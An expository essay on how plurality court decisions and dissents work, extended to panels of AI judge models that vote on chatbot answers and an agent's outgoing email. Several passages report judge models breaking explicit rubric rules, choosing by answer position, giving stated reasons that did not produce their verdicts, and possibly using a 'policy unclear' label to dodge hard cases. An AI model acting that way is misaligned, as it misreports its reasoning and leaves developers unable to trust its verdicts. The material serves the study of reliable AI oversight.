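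This works because one rationale is contained in the other. Black and Douglas's view leads to protection in every case where the three justices' test does, and in others too, so they in effect voted for the narrower rule as well.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the narrowest opinion doesn't have to be the plurality opinion. In the tariff case, a claim of power that fails an ordinary reading of the statute also fails the stricter requirement of clear authorization. If Kagan's group had refused to join any of Roberts's opinion, courts applying *Marks* would have followed the group's approach, because it blocks fewer presidential actions.

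### Nine appeals courts against two

*Marks* helps much less when the rationales are independent, so that each leads to the result in some cases where the other doesn't. *Freeman v. United States* (2011) raised this problem. Some defendants plead guilty under an agreement that fixes their sentence. The Court had to decide whether such a prisoner could seek a shorter sentence after the government lowered the range of prison terms recommended by the federal sentencing guidelines.

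Four justices would have allowed this whenever the guideline range had played a relevant part in the judge's decision to approve the agreement or set the sentence. Four others would never have allowed it. Sotomayor would have allowed it only if the agreement itself tied the sentence to a guideline range. Freeman's agreement did, so he won five to four.

Neither Sotomayor's test nor the plurality's is fully contained in the other. Sotomayor's usually helps fewer prisoners, so it looks like the narrowest ground, but a prisoner whose agreement specified a guideline range that the judge then ignored would qualify under her test and not under the plurality's.

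The Congressional Research Service's *What Happens When Five Supreme Court Justices Can't Agree?* (2018) describes two ways lower courts read *Marks*. Some compare reasoning and follow an opinion only if it is a common denominator of the views that produced the result. Others compare results and follow whichever opinion decides the case on the most limited basis, even if most justices rejected its reasoning. After *Freeman*, nine federal appeals courts followed Justice Sotomayor's opinion. The Ninth and D.C. Circuits found no controlling opinion and adopted the plurality's view because they found it more persuasive.

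This difference decided whether Erik Hughes could ask for a shorter sentence. He had agreed to 180 months in prison for drug and gun offenses, and his guideline range was 188 to 235 months. Less than two months later, the sentencing commission adopted a change that lowered the range to 151 to 188. The Eleventh Circuit turned him down under Sotomayor's test because his agreement didn't mention a range, though he would have been eligible under the plurality's test.

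Hughes took his case to the Supreme Court, which agreed to consider what *Marks* requires. At the argument, Justice Alito asked about a group of friends choosing a film. Four want a romantic comedy, two want a romantic comedy in French, and four want a mystery. Alito doubted that the two were a logical subset of those who want a romantic comedy. The first four may prefer a mystery to reading subtitles, even though a French romantic comedy is a romantic comedy, so a position can sound narrower without having the support of the people who hold the broader one.

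In *Hughes v. United States* (2018), a Supreme Court majority settled the sentencing question in Hughes's favor without addressing *Marks*. Sotomayor joined the majority. She still thought her reading in *Freeman* was the most convincing, but she acknowledged that it had caused confusion and unequal treatment. SCOTUSblog commented that the most notable feature of the case for anyone outside federal criminal law was the justices' decision not to take up *Marks*.

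### One justice's view of jury verdicts

In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), a lone justice's theory allowed states to convict people of serious crimes without a unanimous jury. Four justices thought the Constitution's Sixth Amendment didn't require unanimity, four thought it required unanimity in both state and federal trials, and Justice Powell thought it required unanimity only in federal trials.

| | Does the Sixth Amendment require unanimity? | Does the same rule apply to states? | Uphold the state conviction? |
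|---|---|---|---|
| Four justices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four justices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Powell | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 8–1 | Yes, 5–4 |

This is a doctrinal paradox, and the Court would have overturned the conviction if the justices had voted on each issue separately. If the opinions are compared by their results, Justice Powell's rests on the narrowest ground, because he would uphold non-unanimous verdicts only in state courts. But eight justices rejected his reasoning, as had majorities in earlier cases.

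Evangelisto Ramos was sentenced to life without parole in Louisiana after ten of twelve jurors voted to convict him. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), six Supreme Court justices voted to reverse the conviction. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Breyer, argued that *Apodaca* had never become a binding precedent, because one justice can't commit the Court to a proposition it has already rejected. The dissenters, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, thought the only fitting reply was "Really?"

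Gorsuch supported the argument with an imaginary case about whether police need a warrant to read someone's email. Four justices think they do, and four think they don't. The ninth thinks they do but would exclude illegally obtained evidence only from felony trials, and the case involves a lesser offense. That justice's vote decides the case, but if the justice's view also became law, one person could overturn the settled rule that courts exclude such evidence from all criminal trials.

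The example shows why the deciding vote shouldn't automatically supply the rule. But Louisiana and Oregon had used non-unanimous juries for decades, and a lower court that treated *Apodaca* as setting no precedent would have had to disregard the one thing five justices had agreed on, that such a conviction could stand. Gorsuch's argument about *Apodaca*'s status had only three votes, including his own, so that part of *Ramos* was itself a plurality opinion.

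### What could replace the *Marks* rule

Hughes's lawyers proposed keeping the *Marks* rule only for cases where one rationale contains another. In other cases, no opinion would control. The government objected that the Court would then lose the ability to set a nationwide rule when its members agree on a result for different reasons. The size of that loss is disputed. One scholar cited by the Congressional Research Service thought this approach could leave lower courts without useful guidance from many, perhaps most, plurality decisions.

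Stearns (2018) argued in a brief to the Court that *Marks* works only when the opinions line up along a single dimension, such as from most to least willing to reduce a sentence. Stearns thought opinions rarely fail to line up and did not count *Freeman* as an exception. If the opinions in *Freeman* do line up, Sotomayor's is in the middle, between those of the four justices who would have allowed more reductions and the four who would have allowed none.

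Williams suggests in *Questioning Marks* that later courts look at the result instead of picking an opinion. A court would be bound only if every rationale that supported the result would lead to the same result in the new case. Otherwise, it could use its own judgment. Courts would have to treat a prisoner like Freeman as eligible, because his agreement and his judge had both relied on the guidelines. The Eleventh Circuit could have decided either way about Hughes. *Apodaca* would have required lower courts to uphold non-unanimous state convictions, since Powell and the other four justices in the majority would all have upheld them, but it would not have bound lower courts in federal trials.

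The main drawback is that courts with this freedom will disagree, so two prisoners with the same agreement could get different answers. The advantage is that nobody has to follow a theory that eight justices rejected.

Other briefs in *Hughes* went further and urged the Court to treat a decision as precedent only when a majority expressly agrees on a rule. Re (2018), in *Brief of Professor Richard M. Re as Amicus Curiae*, asked the justices directly whether to abandon *Marks*. Under a strict majority requirement, however, people who relied on the *Memoirs* test would have had no protection, even though five justices would in practice have enforced it. Justice Breyer suggested keeping the *Marks* rule and telling lower courts to apply it with common sense, but they had been doing roughly that when they split nine to two.

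### Two panels of five judge models

A model trained on a panel's verdicts, or a later judge model told to follow them, has to extend those verdicts to new cases, as a lower court does. How far it should extend them depends on how the judges' reasons relate to each other.

Suppose five judge models review an answer that tells a parent how much ibuprofen to give a child, without asking what the child weighs. Judges A and B reject it on the grounds that a chatbot should never recommend a dose. Judge C rejects it because a child's dose depends on weight. Judges D and E approve it on the grounds that there is nothing wrong with recommending doses. The answer fails three to two. The table shows how the same judges would vote on later answers if they applied the same reasons.

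| Later answer | A and B | C | D and E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's dose, weight unknown | Reject | Reject | Approve | Rejected 3–2 |
| Child's dose, weight known | Reject | Approve | Approve | Approved 3–2 |
| Adult's dose | Reject | Approve | Approve | Approved 3–2 |

The reasons are nested, because A and B would reject everything C would. As in *Memoirs*, the narrowest reason is the rule the panel would enforce, so the decision supports "Don't give a child's dose without knowing the child's weight," even though only one judge holds exactly that view. A developer who instead took the most common reason on the winning side would teach the model never to recommend a dose, although three of the five judges would allow it for adults.

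Now suppose the panel reviews a letter a chatbot wrote to a user's landlord. Judge A rejects it because it includes the landlord's home address, judge B because it threatens a lawsuit, and judge C because it is 900 words long. Each has considered the other two objections and doesn't think they justify rejection. D and E approve it, so the letter also fails by three votes to two.

None of these reasons contains another. A later letter that includes only the address would lose one vote, and a letter with the address and the threat would lose two, so the panel would approve both. The decision supports only a rule that rejects letters with all three features. No judge believes in that rule, just as no judge in *Hanover* believed in the three-part rule that Greenberg offered to trial courts.

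If each feature appears in one letter in five, independently of the others, all three appear in 0.8 percent of letters (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and at least one appears in 48.8 percent. A model that learned perfectly from this panel's verdicts would therefore accept nearly every letter that any judge objects to. That may be right if the objections are trivial. If one of them is about privacy, the developer should decide whether home addresses are allowed, because that can't be determined from the votes.

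A model trained on enough verdicts about medical answers could learn judge C's rule without seeing any reasons, because the panel's results always match it. But a model following only the first verdict couldn't determine whether the problem was that the case involved a child, that the weight was missing, or that the answer gave a dose at all.

A judge model that has the reasons could follow Williams's approach. It would reject a new answer automatically if every reason behind the old rejection applied, and send it to a fresh vote if only some did. That would send 48 percent of the landlord letters to a fresh vote, which could be expensive. The panel could avoid some of these votes by discussing the first letter until three judges agreed on a reason. But if a judge changes its reason only to produce a tidy rule, the rule may be worse. Alternatively, the developer can apply the verdict only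 to that letter and tell later judges not to treat it as a precedent, as the Third Circuit does with some of its opinions.

All of this assumes the judges disagree about standards. If B and C had overlooked the landlord's address, all five might support a rule against including one. Other judges may support a reason that only one judge gives.

### When a rubric doesn't settle the trade-off

A judge model can also fill a gap in its instructions without disclosing it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies rubrics that list several criteria without ranking their importance. Suppose someone asks how to get to campus. One answer gives two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other gives a single way and stays within 12 words. Each meets a different two of the rubric's four criteria, so the rubric permits either to win. If the first answer's criteria carry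 35 percent of the weight each and the others 15 percent each, the first answer wins by 70 to 30. If the weights are reversed, it loses by the same margin.

Pan and colleagues built 4,200 pairs of answers to simple questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and compared the answers in each pair on five yes-or-no criteria. In 1,345 pairs the criteria conflicted, with each answer better on at least one. In the main test, the researchers told the judges which answer did better on each criterion, so the judges didn't have to read the answers. The researchers instructed them to pick a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to label conflicts "underdetermined". They expressly forbade the judges to use weights, priorities or majority voting.

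Six open-weight models, all running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled every pair that had no conflict. When a pair did conflict, they still picked a winner 9 percent (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81 percent (GLM-4-9B) of the time.

The researchers then swapped the order of the answers. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer both times, and that answer always won on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned deciding by majority. But these were only about a quarter of the cases in which a model had picked a winner in the original order. GLM-4-9B often chose an answer because of its position, so much of its high rate reflects position bias rather than a hidden view about which criteria matter.

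Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. Reasoning helped less when judges had to read the answers themselves and the instructions didn't say how to resolve the trade-off. Under those conditions GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, including 119 (29.8 percent of the 400) where it stated no premise that would justify the choice. With the explicit rule, it picked no winners on the same material, but the researchers had also changed the output format, which may explain some of the difference.

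GPT-6.1-sol stated its premise more often on realistic chatbot answers, doing so in 29 of the 36 cases where it picked a winner despite reporting a conflict.

### Making judges declare the extra premise

Pan and colleagues recommend first checking whether every weighting the rubric allows gives the same winner. If it does, the verdict follows from the rubric. If it doesn't, the judge should either decline to pick a winner or declare the extra premise it needs, so that software can record the premise and recompute the result. They call this explicit completion.

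They tested the idea on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. The strict rule, which decides only when no criteria conflict, settled 78.0 percent of 30,425 comparisons. When both the rule and the person picked a winner, their choices differed 0.9 percent of the time.

The researchers then added the premise that each criterion carries between 20 and 40 percent of the weight. If three criteria favor one answer and the fourth favors the other, the three always win, because the fourth can carry at most 40 percent. If two criteria favor an answer, one opposes it and one is tied, the premise doesn't settle the comparison, because the two might carry only 40 percent together and the opposing one might also carry 40 percent. The premise settled 756 more comparisons, or 2.5 percent of the total. The disagreement rate on these was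 3.9 percent, over four times as high as under the strict rule.

Another premise let the safety criterion carry up to 55 percent of the weight. The other three might then carry only 45 percent, so they would no longer always outweigh it. This left 238 of the 756 extra comparisons undecided and halved the disagreements among the 756, from 28 to 14. A developer can read these premises, see the effects of each and choose between them, which isn't possible when the judge doesn't state its premise.

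Inferring the premise from past choices worked less well. On another dataset, MultiPref, Pan and colleagues estimated each person's weights from up to four earlier choices in which the criteria conflicted. The estimates determined a winner in 110 more comparisons. People had picked an overall winner in 106 of these, but in 16 of the 106 they had picked the other answer. For two of the 80 people, no fixed set of weights fitted even those few earlier choices. A model given a panel's verdicts without the reasons has to rely on the same kind of inference.

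Declaring a premise also doesn't help if the judge scores the criteria differently from the people it is supposed to represent. When Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to a person's own scores in MultiPref, the result differed from that person's overall choice 0.6 percent of the time. When they used the average of three other people's scores for the same comparisons, it differed 28.8 percent of the time. Judge models have this problem too. On 23 pairs where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 usable verdicts despite the explicit rule. It had followed the rule correctly each time, because its own scores showed no conflict.

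A panel can count its judges' declared premises like votes. If three of five judges reject an answer and all declare that safety outweighs brevity, later judges can treat that as the panel's rule until someone rewrites the rubric. If the three declare unrelated premises, the panel has a result but no shared reason for it, as with the landlord letter. A declared premise may not be what produced the verdict, so it is worth testing the judge on a few more pairs of answers in which safety and brevity conflict, to check that it prefers the safer one.

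## Recording votes, reasons and dissent

A panel's reasons can guide later decisions only if someone writes them down. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that ordered the sterilization of people the state called "mental defectives". The printed decision ends with "Mr. Justice Butler dissents." He gave no reasons, and *Judicial Independence, Collegiality, and the Problem of Dissent in Multi-Member Courts* (Donald, 2019) cites a scholar who later explored what they might have been. Later readers could see that Butler objected but not whether he thought the law cruel, the procedure unfair or the evidence false, so they had no reasoning to build on.

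### What a written dissent adds

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the Court held by seven votes to two that Black people whose ancestors had come to America as slaves could never be citizens. Justice Curtis replied in dissent that Black people were citizens of at least five states when the nation was founded. He disputed a premise the majority needed, using a fact readers could check. Ginsburg (2007), in *The Role of Dissenting Opinions*, treats his opinion as a classic example of a dissent written for a later day.

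Other dissents aim for a quick change in the law, and Ginsburg had written one that year. Lilly Ledbetter was a manager at a Goodyear tire plant, where men in the same job earned 15 to 40 percent more than she did. The Court threw out her discrimination claim because she hadn't complained within 180 days of each pay decision. Ginsburg objected that workers often don't know by then what their colleagues earn. The four dissenting votes alone would have shown that those justices thought the claim was in time, but not what they thought was wrong with the deadline. Congress changed how the deadline works in 2009.

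A written dissent also gives the majority objections to answer. When Justice Ginsburg wrote the opinion that opened the Virginia Military Institute to women, Justice Scalia showed her his dissent early. She recalls in *In Memoriam Tribute*, in the Harvard Law Review, that it took her to task "on things large and small". She spent the weekend on her reply and thought that answering the dissent made the final opinion more persuasive. On another occasion, a dissent she had drafted for herself and one colleague persuaded enough of the other justices to become the opinion of the Court.

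Brennan's *In Defense of Dissents* (1986) adds that a dissenter can point out the limits of a ruling that seems too broad. He called this "damage control", in a passage quoted by Cockle Legal Briefs. In the earlier example of the child's ibuprofen dose, a dissenting judge model could note that the verdict does not apply to adults. Scalia also had later readers in mind, saying in 2008 that he was "advocating for the future" in his dissents, according to Reason's *Will Scalia's Angry Dissents Win the Future?*.

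### Time and clarity

Donald lists two main drawbacks of dissent for the court. It can damage the court's public standing, and it makes the majority opinion longer and harder to write. Epstein and colleagues put the extra length at about 1,400 words. Readers therefore have more to read before they know what the rule is.

Ginsburg accepts that the Court gives clearer guidance when it issues a single opinion. She tries to follow Justice Brandeis, who thought that in most matters settling a rule is more important than settling it correctly. Brandeis sometimes wrote a dissent and then withheld it because the majority had improved its opinion or because he expected the ruling to do little harm.

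Law & Liberty's *The Indispensability of Judicial Dissent* objects that judges often can't tell which cases will matter, because a series of minor exceptions can eventually undo a doctrine. This objection is stronger for AI panels, because a developer may use one minor verdict to train a model that answers millions of people.

Judge models can write a dissent in seconds, so reading one takes longer than writing it. If a panel splits on 50 messages a day and produces one 100-word dissent each time, reading all 5,000 words would take about 20 minutes, though nobody has to read them all every day. A sensible rule would require a short reason for every vote and reserve longer opinions for cases that other panels are likely to follow.

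### Keeping each judge's vote

Zhang and colleagues saved every judge's score and rationale for their legal-consultation benchmark, along with the exact model version, the time of the run and any recusal. This let them check, on 168,383 sets of three scores, how much their results depended on taking the median instead of the average. On two measures, whether the model asked the right questions and whether its memo dealt with the right legal issues, the choice moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they had kept only the medians, they would have had to run the judges again to learn this.

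Votes from weak judges can be worth keeping too, even if they never change a result. Suppose one judge is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and they err independently. If the two possible answers are equally likely, the panel should always follow the better judge. But when the weaker judge agrees, the chance that the verdict is right rises to 93 percent, and when the weaker judge disagrees, it falls to 86 percent. Knowing this would help someone decide which verdicts to check.

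*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested this idea on four benchmarks in which judges pick the better of two answers. The judges included language models and reward models, which are trained to score answers. Li used half of each benchmark to set each judge's weight and to calibrate the panel's probabilities, so that answers given a 70 percent chance would be right about 70 percent of the time. Li then tested the panel on the other half. Li repeated this for 100 random splits, running each split once with all the judges and once with only the most accurate ones.

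The measure was a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the panel assigned to the correct answer. A panel that assigns 90 percent to the correct answer has a loss of 0.11, and one that assigns it 10 percent has a loss of 2.30.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Judges | Loss, five best judges | Loss, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
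| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel also beat the three best judges on every benchmark. It beat the ten best on all but LLMBar, where two of the judges were right only 41 and 45 percent of the time. On JudgeBench, keeping only one judge from each of nine families made the estimates worse. Before calibration, though, removing weak judges helped. The five best judges were right on 79.3 percent of the JudgeBench pairs, while all 38 together were right on 73.9 percent.

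The calibrated losses look too low. Any wrong verdict has a loss of at least 0.69, the loss at a probability of 50 percent, so with an average loss of 0.016, at most 2.3 percent of verdicts can be wrong. Yet the same judges were wrong on 26 percent of pairs before calibration, which only rescales the panel's probability for each pair. Rescaling can't normally remove that many mistakes. It could if the correct answer nearly always had the same label in the data, because the calibration step would then learn to favor that label. The main text doesn't explain the drop, so a developer shouldn't count on gains of this size.

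Li proves, however, that if a developer knew exactly how the votes relate to the right answer, an extra vote could never make the best estimate worse. A judge who is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 70 percent, since the developer can reverse the vote. In practice the developer has to estimate these relationships, and poor estimates can cancel the benefit. That is a reason to save all the votes and decide later which ones to use.

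### Training on vote shares

Suppose five raters compare two chatbot answers and three prefer the first. A developer can train a model to predict that the first answer wins, or to predict a 60 percent preference for it. The usual training loss is

loss = −s × ln(q) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − q)

Here s is the target and q is the model's prediction, and the loss is lowest when they are equal. If the target is the vote share, the model learns to predict 60 percent. If the target is the majority label, s is 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty, just as it would if all five raters had agreed.

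Larger panels make the distortion worse. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the first answer in each of many similar comparisons. If one randomly chosen person labels each comparison, 60 percent of the labels favor the first answer, and the model learns the right figure. If a majority of five people decides each label, the first answer wins 68 percent of the time, and with 101 people it wins about 98 percent. OpenAI's practice of giving most comparisons to a single contractor therefore avoided this distortion, although it hid the disagreement on each item.

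A 60 percent target makes sense if the raters are expressing preferences, but if the question has a right answer, the vote share can differ from the probability that the majority is right. If five independent judges are each right 80 percent of the time, and two answers are equally likely before the vote, a three-to-two vote makes the majority's answer 80 percent likely to be right, and a four-to-one vote makes it 98 percent likely. When judges share mistakes, the vote share can instead be too high, as it was when Kohli's nine judges were unanimous but wrong. For questions of fact, a developer should therefore check vote shares against known answers before training on them.

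Vote shares from judge models also can't replace those from people, because even Li, Yu and Li's 32 judges matched the human split no better than a handful of people would.

Sometimes a developer needs to know who disagreed as well as how many. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked 4,500 people to write an opinion on a public question and then rate a model-written summary of other people's opinions. They trained a small model to predict each rating from the question, the summary and the rater's own opinion. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.48 on average, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model. The small model had a large advantage because it had trained on ratings of the same kind. But it could not have learned who would object to a summary if the researchers had kept only average ratings.

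### Verdicts that hide an unclear case

A complete set of votes can still mislead if the judges had to answer yes or no when neither was right. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a language model can settle on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the people who would normally argue about it. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a new law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but once the model answers yes or no, nobody looking at the list can tell that the answer was in doubt.

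Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish cases that fall between two categories from cases that fit no category. A case between "allowed" and "prohibited" may need a more precise boundary, while a case outside both may need a new category.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios. When the principle concerned what benefits humanity, the judges disagreed on 85 percent of scenarios. The researchers who ran it saw this as inconsistency and proposed clearer rules to reduce it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think much of the disagreement reflects questions on which reasonable people differ, so agreement among the judges would only have hidden the problem. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how much of the disagreement is inconsistency and how much is reasonable difference.

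Developers can find unclear cases by having a model apply several rewordings of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy. This won't catch a case that the model decides the same way every time for no good reason, so judges also need a way to report that the policy doesn't settle the case. A judge must still allow or block an agent's email, but the record can list "block" as the action and "policy unclear" as the finding. Some judges may use that label instead of doing the hard work, which a developer can detect by including cases with clear answers.

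### Reasons that did not produce the vote

An AI judge's stated reason may have had little to do with its vote. A model with position bias, like GLM-4-9B in Pan and colleagues' tests, is unlikely to give the answer's position in the prompt as its reason for choosing it. Court records have a similar weakness, because an appellate judge who joins an opinion to avoid the trouble of dissenting has signed reasons they don't believe.

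A developer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and asking again. Suppose a judge model blocks 100 emails and each time gives a confidential attachment as the decisive reason. When the developer removes the attachments, the judge still blocks 60 of the emails. It may have had a second sufficient reason for blocking some of those, so it should identify the remaining objection. If it can't, the attachment probably wasn't the decisive reason.

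Judge models change some of their verdicts even on an identical request, so the 40 reversals need a check too. The developer should resubmit the 100 original emails unchanged and count how many verdicts change.

### Summaries that leave out the minority

Few people will read every opinion in a large file, so a developer may ask a language model to summarize them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested how well such summaries represent minority views. The study collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI has changed people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries from every model tested were worse at representing the people who said yes than at representing everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. By comparison, the best and worst of 18 models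 differed by 0.07 in overall quality.

The researchers then used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For random groups of the same size, the gap was at most 0.002. The people with unusual opinions barely overlapped with those who felt outnumbered. One respondent argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, but didn't consider this an unusual view. People who felt outnumbered often gave common answers, such as being unsure what tariffs would do.

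The scores came from the small model trained on human ratings, and that model may score unusual opinions inaccurately. This would produce a gap even if the summaries were fair. Still, a developer can avoid the risk with little effort by keeping each dissent in the dissenter's own words and linking to it from any summary.

### One split decision on file

Return to the agent that wants to email a supplier new delivery dates with a production forecast attached. Its three overseers vote privately, exchange reasons and vote again. The panel blocks the email by two votes to one. The file begins with the entries that apply to everyone:

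- **Rule:** Outgoing message policy, version 4. The agent may send a message only if someone has authorized it and it contains no confidential data. The overseers vote on the outcome.
- **Evidence seen:** The draft, the forecast, two messages from the manager, and pages 1 to 4 of a nine-page supplier agreement.

| | First overseer | Second overseer | Third overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Comes from the company that built the agent | None | None |
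| First vote: authorized? | Yes | Yes | No |
| First vote: free of confidential data? | Yes | No | Yes |
| First vote: send? | Yes | No | No |
| Final vote: authorized? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final vote: free of confidential data? | Yes | No | No |
| Final vote: send? | Yes | No | No |
| Confidence in final vote | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| Decisive reason | The agreement lets the supplier see forecasts for parts it makes | The forecast includes a product the company hasn't announced | The unannounced product, which the second overseer pointed out |
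| Fact that would change the vote | A clause that excludes unannounced products | A public announcement of the product | A clause that covers unannounced products |

Later readers can use the recorded version of the rule to tell whether the verdict still applies after the policy changes. For judge models, the file should also give the exact model version and the date, as Zhang and colleagues' records do. If an overseer returns an unreadable answer, the entry should be "no vote", so that nobody counts a formatting error as an objection.

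The panel blocks the email two to one in both the first and final votes, so the result alone would hide a change in the objectors' reasons. At first the two objectors have different reasons, but by the end they agree on one, so the agent should remove the forecast rather than go back to the manager for permission. The first votes also show that only one overseer found the confidential data without help, so the two final votes against the forecast shouldn't count as independent discoveries.

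Overseers' confidence figures become useful once there are many records. If the first overseer is right only half the time when it reports 70 percent, the developer can discount its figures. Many records also make the entry on conflicts of interest useful, because the developer can check whether overseers from the agent's own company approve more of its messages than the others do.

Later panels can follow the decisive reason, which in this case is that the company shouldn't send suppliers forecasts for unannounced products. The fact that would change the vote gives the developer a way to test that reason and shows reviewers where to look. The first and third overseers say that a clause in the agreement could change their votes, and the list of evidence shows that nobody on the panel saw pages 5 to 9. Someone should read those pages before the company treats the verdict as a rule.

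## Deciding who sees the dissent

The file on the supplier email shows how each overseer voted and why, but the developer still has to decide who may read it. Outsiders could learn how many overseers dissented, why they dissented, or who they were. Courts differ in which of these details they reveal.

| Body | Vote count | Dissenters' reasons | Dissenters' names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Courts of the US and UK | Public | Public if written | Public |
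| European Court of Human Rights | Public | Public if written | Public if the judge chooses |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | Public if the court chooses | Public if written | Public if the judge writes |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Often unclear | Public | Secret |

### Signed, optional and secret dissents

After John Marshall became chief justice in 1801, the US Supreme Court stopped publishing a separate opinion from each justice and began issuing a single opinion, usually unanimous. *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone, 2014) recounts that Thomas Jefferson wanted to require separate opinions again so that Congress could monitor individual judges. Signed opinions make this possible because anyone can compare a judge's votes across cases and ask why the judge relied on a principle in one case but gave it no weight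 in the next.

Public dissent can also make the majority sharpen its arguments, as Ginsburg found and the political scientist Daniel Naurin notes in The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent*. Charles Evans Hughes, a former justice and future chief justice, conceded in 1928 that dissents weaken the force of a judgment. But he thought a court of last resort should not record a "merely formal" unanimity that hides strong disagreement, however the public reacts to the split.

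In Germany's Federal Constitutional Court and the European Court of Human Rights, judges who disagree may attach a separate opinion but don't have to, so they can save public disagreement for cases that deserve it. The drawback is that a German judgment without a separate opinion may still have had opponents, so readers can't assume it was unanimous. The European Court of Human Rights avoids this problem by giving the vote count in its judgments.

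The Court of Justice of the EU deliberates in secret and issues one judgment. The judges' names appear on it, but an outsider can't tell whether a bench of fifteen agreed or split eight to seven. The constitutional courts of France and Austria also issue a single judgment without published dissents.

The best argument for secrecy is that it protects judges who are eligible for reappointment. Judges of the EU court serve six-year terms, which their governments can renew. If they signed their votes, a government could check whether its judge had sided with it before deciding on another term. Since 2010, judges of the European Court of Human Rights have instead served a single nine-year term, so they can dissent openly without worrying about re-election, though they may still need a job at home afterwards.

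Secrecy may also protect a court's authority. Learned Hand, a US appeals judge, wrote in 1958 that "disunity cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which that authority depends. He thought that when people learn that even the experts are unsure, they feel free to ignore the answer if they don't expect to get caught. Researchers have tested whether people behave this way.

### Whether a split costs a court support

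Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009), in *Courting the Public*, showed students mock newspaper reports of Supreme Court rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy, some unanimous and others decided by a bare majority. Unanimity raised support on all three subjects, although later accounts differ on whether it did so among people who opposed the ruling. The participants were all political science students at one California university. The reports also stated whether the Court had followed precedent, which may have affected how the students reacted to the vote.

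Salamone's experiment tested the effect of the vote alone. About 600 Americans read one-sentence reports of invented rulings on same-sex unions, employers reading text messages on company phones, and contract disputes. The reports gave the vote as nine to nothing, eight to one or five to four, or didn't mention it. Participants who disagreed with a ruling said whether they accepted it as final or thought someone should try to change it.

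The vote had no clear effect on acceptance of the ruling on same-sex unions, where opinions were strongest. On contract disputes, opponents accepted the ruling about 17 percentage points more often if they read that it was unanimous or eight to one. On text messages, dissent seemed to increase acceptance among opponents, from 32 percent when they knew nothing about the vote to 46 percent when they read that it was five to four. With only 57 to 73 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. It grew to 30 points and became statistically significant only after an adjustment that made the groups more alike, so it is weaker evidence than the result on contracts.

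Norway's Supreme Court resisted publishing its judges' opinions for over four decades, partly out of concern for its reputation, and gave way in 1863. About one decision in five now includes a dissent. In *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, Bentsen (2019) asked 1,085 Norwegians about three invented rulings. The rulings were about whether children could stay in Norway after parents living there illegally were deported, whether employers could read messages on work phones, and whether neighbors had to try mediation before going to court. Some participants read that the vote was unanimous, others read that it was three to two, and the rest read nothing about the vote.

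Reporting a three-to-two vote raised acceptance of the asylum ruling by 9 percentage points compared with giving no information. It raised acceptance of the other two rulings by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Reporting a unanimous vote had no significant effect on any of the three. Bentsen suggests that a dissent shows people that the judges heard both sides. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't ask participants whether the process seemed fair.

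These studies conflict partly because they compared different things. Zink and colleagues compared unanimity with a split, so their results can't show whether unanimity helped or division hurt. The later experiments added a group that knew nothing about the vote. On the asylum ruling, unanimity raised acceptance by 5 points and a split raised it by 9. That difference is too small to show that Norwegians prefer a divided court to a united one.

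Other differences are harder to explain. Salamone found that dissent increased acceptance only among people who disliked the ruling, and not on the most heated subject. Bentsen found that it did so among both supporters and opponents, but only on the most heated subject. In both experiments, the vote mattered much less than whether people liked the result. Among Norwegians who were told nothing about the vote, acceptance was 53 to 68 points lower among a ruling's opponents than among its supporters.

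The American results may also be out of date. *Supremely Polarizing* (Davis and Hitt, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats now view the Supreme Court very differently, so a finding about "the public" from 2009 or 2014 may no longer describe either group.

Everyone in an experiment also sees the vote, while real splits affect who hears about a case at all. *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) let a city take private homes for economic development. The case had attracted little national attention before the Court announced its five-to-four decision. Of 23 newspapers in one collection, 15 then ran editorials on it, and 13 of those criticized the majority. The seizure of people's homes may explain much of that criticism, but newspapers tend to give divided decisions more coverage, and more hostile coverage.

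### Whether governments obey split judgments

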